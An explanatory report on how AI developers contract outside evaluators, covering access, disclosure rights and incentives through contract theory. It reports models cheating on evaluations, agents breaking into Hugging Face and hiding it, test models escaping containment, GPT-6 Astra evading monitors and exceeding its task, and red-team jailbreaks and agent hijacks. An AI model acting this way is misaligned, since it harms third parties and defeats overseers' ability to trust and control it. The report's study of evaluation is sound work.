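# Contracting outside evaluators of AI models: control rights, disclosure and incentives

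## What do outside evaluators do for AI developers, and how are they engaged?

An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model, or reviews safety claims about it, but isn't part of the company that trained it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta use outside evaluators for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Developers also run their own safety tests, but they bring in outsiders partly for specialist knowledge and partly because the public gives more weight to an outside finding than to a company's account of its own product.

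Much of this work is done shortly before a release and is called pre-deployment testing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again, after which the developer decides whether to release the model. Findings often reach the public through a system card, the technical report that a developer publishes alongside a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers training data and resistance to attack, among other topics, and includes a test conducted with the security firm Gray Swan. The developer writes the card, so outside work appears there in the developer's words. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that the findings of external testing were consistent with its own judgement that the risk from automated AI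 research was low.

When one party engages another to act for it, economists call the first the principal and the second the agent. In an evaluation contract, the developer is the principal and the evaluator is the agent. (An "AI agent", by contrast, is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) The principal and agent labels fit a little awkwardly, since some evaluators see themselves as working for the public. But in the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the evaluator is the "Supplier", and the supplier's own work product counts as confidential information.

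### Who the evaluators are

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put it to NPR at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the evaluator that comes up most often, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing on their models. SecureBio, another nonprofit, supplies biologists and tests of how far a model could help someone misuse biology. It sometimes asks for-profit firms to cover its costs but rules out any funding that depends on the result. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.

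Commercial firms do similar work. Irregular tests how well models can hack, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture for a long-term evaluation role, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Their national security expertise matters most where the relevant facts are classified and a developer may lack the data and staff to judge them.

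### What they do

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts outside assessments by purpose. Some confirm the developer's own work, some address the same question with a different method, and some add expertise or staff. The purpose affects how much control the evaluator has, because an evaluator confirming the developer's work stays within the developer's framework, while one using a different method chooses that method.

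Capability tests measure what a model can do when the tester tries to get its best performance. Developers' safety policies require extra safeguards for models that cross certain thresholds, such as giving substantial help with making a biological weapon, and the tests help show whether a model has crossed one. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. Irregular gives models hacking challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

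Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder take over the systems the agent was using. Evaluators also test the systems that developers use to monitor AI agents inside the company. METR's *Updates* record two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which visiting researchers looked for ways past these systems and found new vulnerabilities both times.

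OpenAI distinguishes red-teaming from expert probing, in which specialists test a model on tasks from their own field and record their judgements in a survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts devised their own biological scenarios and worked through them with a version of the model that does not refuse any requests. The panelists then scored how much the model would help experts like them compared with novices. OpenAI has not always used the terms this way, and its GPT-4 system card classed early capability testing as "expert red teaming".

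Other evaluators review a developer's tests instead of running their own. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous. Few outsiders have the infrastructure for this experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outside assessors to review the method over several weeks. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest.

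Outside evaluators also review risk reports, in which a developer argues that the dangers from its models are acceptably low. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the argument. For a pilot report by Anthropic on sabotage, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For a later report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it had five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, the draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The weakness of the format, which the Frontier Model Forum concedes, is that documents describe the system its designers intended, which may differ from the system in operation.

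Evaluators' newest kind of work is investigating incidents. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and worked together to hide the break-in. METR documented the episode with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control. METR's approach to such cases involves reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

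### One engagement, from scope to release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. Before the release, METR tested the model on long software tasks and SecureBio tested it on biology. Their accounts, along with related cases, show who makes which decisions in an outside evaluation.

The parties first agree on which risks to examine, on which versions of the model, and over how many days. METR focused on capabilities rather than alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) because it thought that catastrophic loss of control from current models was limited more by their capabilities than by their alignment. Time tends to be the scarcest item. NPR reported that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio got four and cut back its assessment. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators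 have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

A scope also has to settle practical matters that can seem minor, such as who checks whether the test systems are connected to the internet. Anthropic found three cases in 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test systems connected to the internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

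The evaluator next signs a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which it promises to keep what it learns secret. The parties must decide what counts as confidential. In the excerpts OpenAI has published, confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and the terms of the contract itself. Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, and at the strict end only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with.

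The developer then grants model access, which covers the versions of the model that the evaluator may use and what it may do with them. METR (2026) received the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards or the trained habit of refusing. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that asked the model to design genetic sequences that slip past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The launch candidate refused outright, while the railfree version beat one commercial screening program on most attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. An evaluator with access only to the launch candidate would have learned nothing about that ability. OpenAI says that it gives deeper access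 when an evaluation requires it, but this leaves open who decides when that is the case.

The evaluator makes most of the decisions during testing. SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI on how to draw out the model's best performance but kept control of its methods. METR had to decide how to score cheating, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. The estimate therefore varied more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule, and METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded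 that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the developer, had shared.

The draft goes back to the developer, who decides what may be published. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it reported that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. SecureBio also shows developers its reports in advance. Its stated policy is that developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but may not hide unfavourable results.

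An evaluator's findings can appear as a summary in the developer's system card or in a report under the evaluator's own name. METR and SecureBio have both published their own reports. SecureBio does so as a rule where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

The developer decides whether to release a model, and sometimes does so before outside evaluators have fully tested it. SecureBio tested Sol's biological safeguards only after the limited release, and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best performers on the same test refuse more than 90%. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK institute could not properly test the final configuration of the earlier GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. The evidence that those safeguards worked therefore came from OpenAI's own red-teaming.

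### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

METR's list of its evaluations starts in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude, when the team was part of the Alignment Research Center. It took its present name that December. Outsiders soon described the work as an audit, so METR published a correction saying that it had not "audited" either model and that the evaluations were informal pilots or research collaborations. They were not audits partly because METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and had no formal expectation that its findings would inform a decision to deploy. OpenAI also had not let the team fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) or test the version it released.

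METR's access to models improved faster than the terms of its engagements. Over the next three years it tested several OpenAI and Anthropic models in partnership with their developers, and by June 2026 it had access to the final version of Sol, though OpenAI could still stop its report. METR's work also expanded beyond individual models. In October 2025 it published reviews of the gpt-oss method and of Anthropic's pilot risk report, and in early 2026 it ran a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the AI agents those companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the four companies gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than any earlier outside evaluation had allowed.

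The incidents of that summer led to the use of embedded evaluators, outside organisations whose staff work within the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with Accenture, in mid-September 2026. By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risk but kept a right to make narrow redactions. These terms apply to the highest of three access tiers that Anthropic is developing.

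OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research group) and Goodfire, which it tied to its voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see source code, training data and monitoring systems and talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

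Whether this amounts to embedding is disputed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The pilots are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI concedes some of this in its announcement, which describes the scope of METR's work as less expansive than METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment, which will examine OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not settled its scope.

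## Why can a contract not specify an evaluation in advance?

Contracts for work with unpredictable results often leave the scope open at first, as OpenAI and METR did with their second assessment. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify, or cannot enforceably specify, what happens in every situation that matters. A complete contingent contract would set each side's duties and rewards for every possible action and event, in terms a court could apply. To write one for an evaluation, the parties would have to list in advance the ways the model might behave, which is what the developer brought in the evaluator to find out.

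### Where the gaps come from

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons economists and legal scholars give for why contracts are incomplete. The paper uses them to draw a parallel with AI training, where a designer's instructions to a system also leave gaps, but the list fits evaluation contracts well.

The simplest reason is that the people writing a contract don't think of everything. For example, a contract in which a buyer promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete until a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas turn up rotten. Evaluation contracts also go out of date quickly because models improve so fast. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, most of the company's tests of autonomous work had saturated, meaning that models scored too high on them to distinguish a strong model from a stronger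 one. Anthropic instead rested its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. If a contract signed a year earlier had specified those tests, an evaluator could have met every term and still told the developer very little.

Writing terms also takes time, and evaluations are short. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the typical turnaround for the firm's cybersecurity evaluations at 48 to 72 hours. In that time, the firm runs thousands of simulations on at least two models, with settings that vary between experiments. Negotiating a clause for each setting could easily take longer than the testing, so the parties write down the main points and rely on shared assumptions for the rest.

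Harder problems come from terms that the parties could write but no court could check. Economists call such matters non-contractible. The clearest case in evaluation is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools and repeated attempts. If a contract requires "reasonable effort" at elicitation and the evaluator reports that the model failed a dangerous task, the model may be incapable of the task, or the tester may have given up too early. A court could count the hours and the attempts, but to judge whether the effort was good enough, it would need to know what a better tester would have found, and somebody would have to run that better test.

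Contracting parties also find it difficult to define in advance what counts as a finding, as METR discovered when it had to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. The parties could have written a scoring rule into the contract, but to choose a sensible one they would have needed to know how often the model would cheat and in what ways.

It is also hard to say when an evaluator has tested enough. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A clause requiring a certain number of tests would not account for this extra confidence, which came from events outside the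 evaluation.

Parties who expect to know more later may deliberately leave gaps in a contract and plan to renegotiate. When Anthropic hired METR to investigate the security incidents of 2026, the agreement ran for eight weeks, and they could extend it by mutual agreement. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but under the agreement as Anthropic describes it, either side could still decline to extend.

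Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also list strategic reasons for leaving gaps in a contract. A party with private information may not mention a possible event, because asking for a clause on it would reveal the information. A developer that suspects a particular weakness in its model faces the same choice when it drafts the scope of a test: it can include the weakness and reveal its suspicion, or leave it out.

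### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Contracts have gaps, and somebody has to decide what happens in them. Grossman and Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), distinguished specific rights, which the contract lists, from residual control rights, which are rights to decide whatever the contract does not settle. On their account, owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it. The main asset in an evaluation is the model, and the developer owns it. If the contract does not mention a fourth day of access, or a version of the model without safeguards, the developer decides whether to provide it.

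Developers also write some control rights into the contract. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions.

The theory's main claim is that these rights matter before anyone uses them. They affect how the parties will bargain later, and the parties consider that bargaining when they decide how much to invest. Economists call the danger hold-up. As Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) explains, an investment that is worth much less outside a particular relationship leaves the investor exposed, because the other side can demand better terms once the money is spent.

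Suppose an evaluator can build a test suite tailored to one developer's model. The suite costs 30 to build and creates 50 of value for the two sides together, a net gain of 20. But the contract cannot describe the suite in advance, and the developer may refuse access once it is built. By then the evaluator has already spent the 30, and both sides get nothing if they fail to agree, so they bargain over the whole 50. An even split gives the evaluator 25, which is 5 less than it spent. Because the evaluator expects this loss, it does not build the suite.

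Now suppose the evaluator has a guaranteed right to use the suite, such as a right to run it on the released model and publish the results. If that right is worth 20 to the evaluator even without an agreement, the two sides bargain only over the remaining 30. The evaluator gets its 20 plus half of 30, which makes 35, so it builds the suite and comes out 5 ahead. The developer gets 15, which is less than the 25 it would have received from an even split but more than the nothing it gets without the guarantee, when the evaluator never builds the suite.

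If the joint value is V and the right is worth r to the evaluator without an agreement, the evaluator receives r plus half of the remaining value, or (V + r)/2. If V is 50 and building costs 30, the evaluator builds only if r is at least 10.

The developer could pay the 30 in advance, but an evaluator that receives the money whatever it builds has no financial reason to build a good suite, and the contract can't define a good one. In lecture slides on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, Hart illustrates this limit of contracts with an investor in a coal mine, who worries that the manager will pay himself a large salary instead of sharing the profits. No contract can rule out every way of doing this, so the investor protects herself by holding votes.

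A stronger right for the evaluator isn't always better, because the developer must invest too. Suppose the suite is useless unless the developer first spends 18 on a secure access system. If the evaluator's right is worth 20, the developer expects to receive 15 and won't spend 18. If the right is worth 12, the evaluator receives 31 and the developer 19, so both cover their costs and the work goes ahead. Grossman and Hart made the same point about firms. When one party buys the residual rights, the other loses them, which weakens its incentives. Hart, in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, says that residual control rights are like any other good in having a best allocation, which depends on the case. Sometimes one owner should hold them all, and sometimes splitting them is more efficient.

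Hart and John Moore extended the model in 1990 to many assets and many firms. As the economics site VoxEU summarises their result, a single owner should hold assets that are highly complementary, meaning that each is worth much more with the other. A tailored suite and the model it tests are complementary, so the theory alone would imply that the developer should own both. But much of the public value of an outside evaluation comes from the developer not owning the tests, and the basic model includes only the parties' own gains.

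The example also suggests that an evaluator without guaranteed rights will instead build general tests that work on any company's models, because it can still use them elsewhere if one developer refuses. Those tests may miss whatever is specific to a particular model.

The exact numbers depend on an even split and on both sides knowing what the suite is worth. For a donor-funded evaluator like METR, most of the 20 would be the value it places on informing the public, so a right to publish could protect its investment about as well as a fee protects a commercial firm's.

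### Cutting costs where the client cannot see

Hold-up explains why an evaluator might invest too little in a relationship. A contractor can also put too much effort into saving money. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied this problem in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), mainly using the example of private prisons. A prison contract can specify the number of beds and meals. It's much harder to specify how well guards must handle a violent prisoner, and a contractor can save money by hiring cheaper, less-trained guards.

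In their model, whoever runs the service can look for ways to cut costs and ways to improve quality. Suppose a contractor finds a change that saves it 10 but lowers quality by an amount worth 15 to the client, and no court can verify the drop in quality. The contractor makes the change because it keeps the saving while the client bears the loss. A public employee with the same idea would need the government's approval, and the government would refuse. But the employee also has less reason to look for improvements, since the government can take much of the benefit, whereas a contractor can negotiate a higher price for them.

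The case for doing the work in-house is strongest when cost-cutting seriously damages quality that nobody can verify and innovation has little to offer. Evaluation fits the first condition quite well, because an evaluator can save hours by reading fewer transcripts or trying fewer prompts, and its report may look much the same. But new ways of testing models are a large part of what outsiders offer, so evaluation fits the second badly.

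The prison model also assumes that the client wants quality, since the government suffers when guards are poorly trained. A developer in a hurry to release an AI model may not mind an evaluation that finds little. In that case, most of the harm from a weak evaluation falls on people outside the contract.

### Could a cleverer contract fill the gaps?

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole thought economists had accepted incomplete contracts too easily. In the hold-up story, the evaluator refuses to build the suite because it can work out that it would receive 25. Maskin and Tirole argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that if the parties can foresee what they will gain or lose, they can write a contract about those gains and losses. They can describe the suite later, provided the contract gives both sides a reason to tell the truth.

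A mechanism like the one Moore and Rafael Repullo devised in 1988 shows how this could work. Suppose the suite is worth 50 to the developer if the evaluator did a good job and 10 if it didn't. Both sides can see the value, but a court can't. The contract requires the developer to declare the value and pay that amount, which tempts it to declare 10 for a good suite. So the contract lets the evaluator challenge a declaration of 10. If it does, the developer pays a fine of 25 and may buy the suite for 30.

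If the suite is really worth 50, the developer will buy it at 30, which shows that it lied. The evaluator collects both the price and the fine, and the developer loses 5 (50 − 30 − 25), whereas it would have broken even by being honest. If the suite is worth 10, the developer declines to buy. The evaluator then also pays a fine of 25, and both fines go to a third party, so the evaluator has no reason to challenge an honest declaration. Both sides therefore tell the truth, nobody pays a fine, and the evaluator earns 50 for a good suite that cost it 30. The court only has to enforce declarations, prices and fines, all of which it can observe.

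This answer is ingenious, but it works only if the parties follow through on penalties that both would prefer to waive. After a failed challenge, for example, the developer and the evaluator could agree to cancel the contract and keep the fines between them. Hart and Moore showed in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, and the future is complex enough, an elaborate contract may do hardly better than no contract at all.

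The mechanism also works only if both sides know what the suite is worth and each knows that the other knows. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that even small doubts about this can destroy the incentive to tell the truth. This seems to me the more damaging objection for AI evaluation, because a developer often can't tell whether a test that found nothing was a good one.

In a later reply, *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), Hart and Moore proposed that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. A party that feels short-changed still does what the contract says but takes less care, which they called shading. Under a loose contract that promises "such access as the evaluator reasonably needs", the two sides can adapt to surprises, but they are likely to disagree about what is reasonable, and the disappointed side may shade. A rigid contract for five days on one version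 of the model leaves less to dispute but fits badly if the model does something unexpected. Mechanisms that use challenges and fines don't remove this problem, because they can cause grievances of their own. Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder found some support for the idea in 2011 in laboratory trading games, where sellers shaded more often under flexible contracts than under rigid ones.

### The 2026 incidents in Irregular's test environment

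The incidents that METR agreed to investigate, in which Claude models reached outside organisations' systems from Irregular's test environment, are an example of such gaps. Anthropic had reported three cases in July. In August, while assembling records for METR, it found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

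Both companies shared responsibility for containment, which means keeping a model inside its test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its prompt told the model it had no internet access, and neither company knew this was false. Either could have caught the error by checking the connections beforehand, watching the logs during the tests or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. In their published accounts, neither company says whose job it was to check.

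Anthropic and Irregular have both accepted some of the blame. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure, and said staff had not set up the isolation as intended, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw.

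This gap was avoidable, because the parties could have foreseen an open internet connection, described it in a sentence and easily checked for it. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, a simple contractual remedy. It is harder to settle in advance whether a test should have internet access at all. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate how much a model could help them.

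A client also struggles to verify how carefully an evaluator monitors its tests. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, so an evaluator could skimp on review for a long time before anyone noticed. There is no evidence that Irregular skimped on review to save money. Keeping the work in-house would not have guaranteed better monitoring either. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. It also found faulty configurations in its internal test environments, although none led to a breach of outside systems.

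Anthropic's response shows why residual control rights matter. Nobody can test its unreleased models without its permission, so it could pause outside cybersecurity evaluations and set new conditions for resuming them. It asked every organisation testing such models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before each evaluation, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor runs as they happen. Tests have no internet access by default. If a test needs it, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds, so that decision is made case by case rather than in advance.

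Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and had acted recklessly. If a contract had attached consequences to an "alignment failure", whether they applied would have depended on which of the two assessments was used.

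The companies also counted the incidents differently, so a duty to report "each incident" would be open to dispute. Irregular described the disclosures as one underlying issue and "not materially separate incidents", while Anthropic counted each case separately. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. He also pointed out that Irregular gave no dates or named owners for its corrective measures, and no criteria by which outsiders could check them.

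Liability is unsettled. The organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to be tested, and a contract between Anthropic and Irregular could not waive their claims. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any of the affected organisations were considering legal action and whether law enforcement had been in touch, but none of the four answered.

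## Which evaluation work do developers contract out, and which do they keep?

Developers run most of their evaluations themselves. They usually keep the tests they repeat during training, the large experiments in which they retrain a model to see how dangerous it could become, and the final judgement about risk. They contract out specialist work in biology and hacking, attacks on safeguards, and tests that are more credible because an outsider designed them.

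### Who did what on recent models

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes this division of work:

| Subject | What Anthropic did | What outsiders did |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Used the model in daily work, tested it on past engineering problems, tracked its overall capability | METR tested it and reviewed information from Anthropic |
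| Biology and chemistry | Ran automated tests; had its own staff try to design harmful agents | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science, the Center for AI Safety and Dyno Therapeutics helped build the tests; Frontier Design Group took part in an exercise with biologists; outside experts probed the model |
| Hacking ability | Ran four sets of tests | Researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere built one of the four, ExploitGym, together with several developers |
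| Safeguards against hacking | Ran an automated attacker | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan attacked them |
| Final risk judgement | Made it | Supplied evidence |

Developers often separate building a test from running it. Outsiders helped write the virology tests, for example, but Anthropic ran them. Once a developer has a copy of a test, it can run it on successive snapshots (saved versions of a model from different points in training) without giving anyone else access to them. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots, then bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

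METR, by contrast, had access for 10 business days. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran its own three tests. The model did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but it fell short of experts in open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion, and wrote that the most important factor was that its staff had used the model extensively before release and did not find it close to replacing them.

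In the July card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five of its own evaluations of hacking ability alongside tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute ran its tests on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into.

OpenAI divides the work in much the same way. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside work on two later models. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and found that the model had cheated on some tasks. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that gets past the model's safeguards on many different requests. Apollo Research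 found that GPT-5.5 did not deliberately do badly on a test when a high score might block its release, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected it was being tested.

The UK institute and Apollo also tested GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the institute found that the model sometimes took actions outside its assigned task, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when the limits were explicit. OpenAI itself investigated a closely related question, whether its monitors could catch the model misbehaving, and reported the results in the system card. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

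### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives names to the three purposes of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

An assessor doing confirmation might repeat one of the developer's tests, review its design, or check the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. For instance, if a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold, an assessor could rerun the tests behind that result. The outside review of OpenAI's retraining experiment on gpt-oss was also confirmation, but the reviewers examined the method rather than repeating the experiment.

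Robustness means testing the same safety claim by a different method. The assessor may choose its own tests, as METR and Apollo do, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. The Forum adds that a developer's own staff can do open-ended testing if they are independent enough of the team that did the original work. Under this definition, public trust in the result is a benefit separate from robustness.

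Supplementation fills a gap in the developer's knowledge or staffing. A biosecurity specialist might design a test that AI researchers couldn't, or a firm might lend testers during a busy period. In these cases the assessor helps produce the developer's evidence, so its involvement does little to show that anyone has checked it.

A single engagement can mix these purposes. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 used new tests, which belong under robustness, but drew most of its evidence from Anthropic. It wasn't full confirmation, since METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A reader told only that "METR tested the model" could easily overestimate how much METR checked.

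### Why developers keep some work and send out the rest

Developers often contract out biology evaluations because the expertise is scarce. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied a test of designing RNA sequences that it had already given to 57 top candidates in the American job market for machine learning in biology. An AI developer would struggle to assemble that comparison group for one model release.

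Anthropic asked METR about automated AI research even though it has plenty of its own experts on the subject, so a need for expertise doesn't explain that request. Outside biologists may also become less necessary as models improve. In the Frontier Design Group exercise, five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. But this was one exercise with five teams, and the specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had missed.

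The difficulty of moving infrastructure and secrets better explains which evaluations developers keep in-house. One of Anthropic's tests, CoBench, places a model in a past version of the company's systems, with its code, logs, internal messages and documents, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. To run this test elsewhere, an evaluator would need a copy of much of the company's systems and records. Anthropic also measures how much AI is speeding up its research, but it cut many of those measures from its public risk report because they were sensitive. OpenAI kept the gpt-oss retraining experiment in-house because outside evaluators lacked the infrastructure.

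Sharing the infrastructure has drawbacks, as the incidents in Irregular's test environment showed, but they depend partly on what the developer will allow. An evaluator can work in the developer's offices instead of taking the developer's systems elsewhere, as in the embedded arrangements of autumn 2026. For the Astra card, OpenAI tested internally how well its monitors catch its models, but outside researchers also spent three weeks on its monitoring systems that year.

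Outsiders who have no arrangement with the developer get much less access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a newsletter article from June 2026, describes independent organisations that tried to test the public version of Claude Fable 5. The model refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5, and their scores partly measured Opus 4.8 instead.

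Developers have outsiders repeat some of their in-house evaluation work because outside results are more credible. Anthropic already had an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls to the protected model in each session, but it still engaged Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs to attack the same safeguards. It also already had a view on automated AI research when METR assessed the subject. Outsiders may find something new, but even an identical result is useful because they don't depend on the product's success in the way the developer does.

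Developers keep the final risk judgement, however, even though that is where the public has most reason to doubt them. This suggests that credibility is not their main concern when they decide what to contract out. They probably keep this judgement because it directly affects whether and when they can sell the model, so handing it over would mean giving up the most control. Anthropic says that outside findings contribute to its risk judgements and launch decisions, but that is far from letting an outsider make them.

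The remaining explanation is that developers contract out tasks they can easily specify. Attacks on safeguards look well suited to a contract because both sides can recognise success. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1, trying to reproduce working attacks on publicly known software flaws. It got no complete attack from the model alone, but reported 11 candidate breaks in the safeguards.

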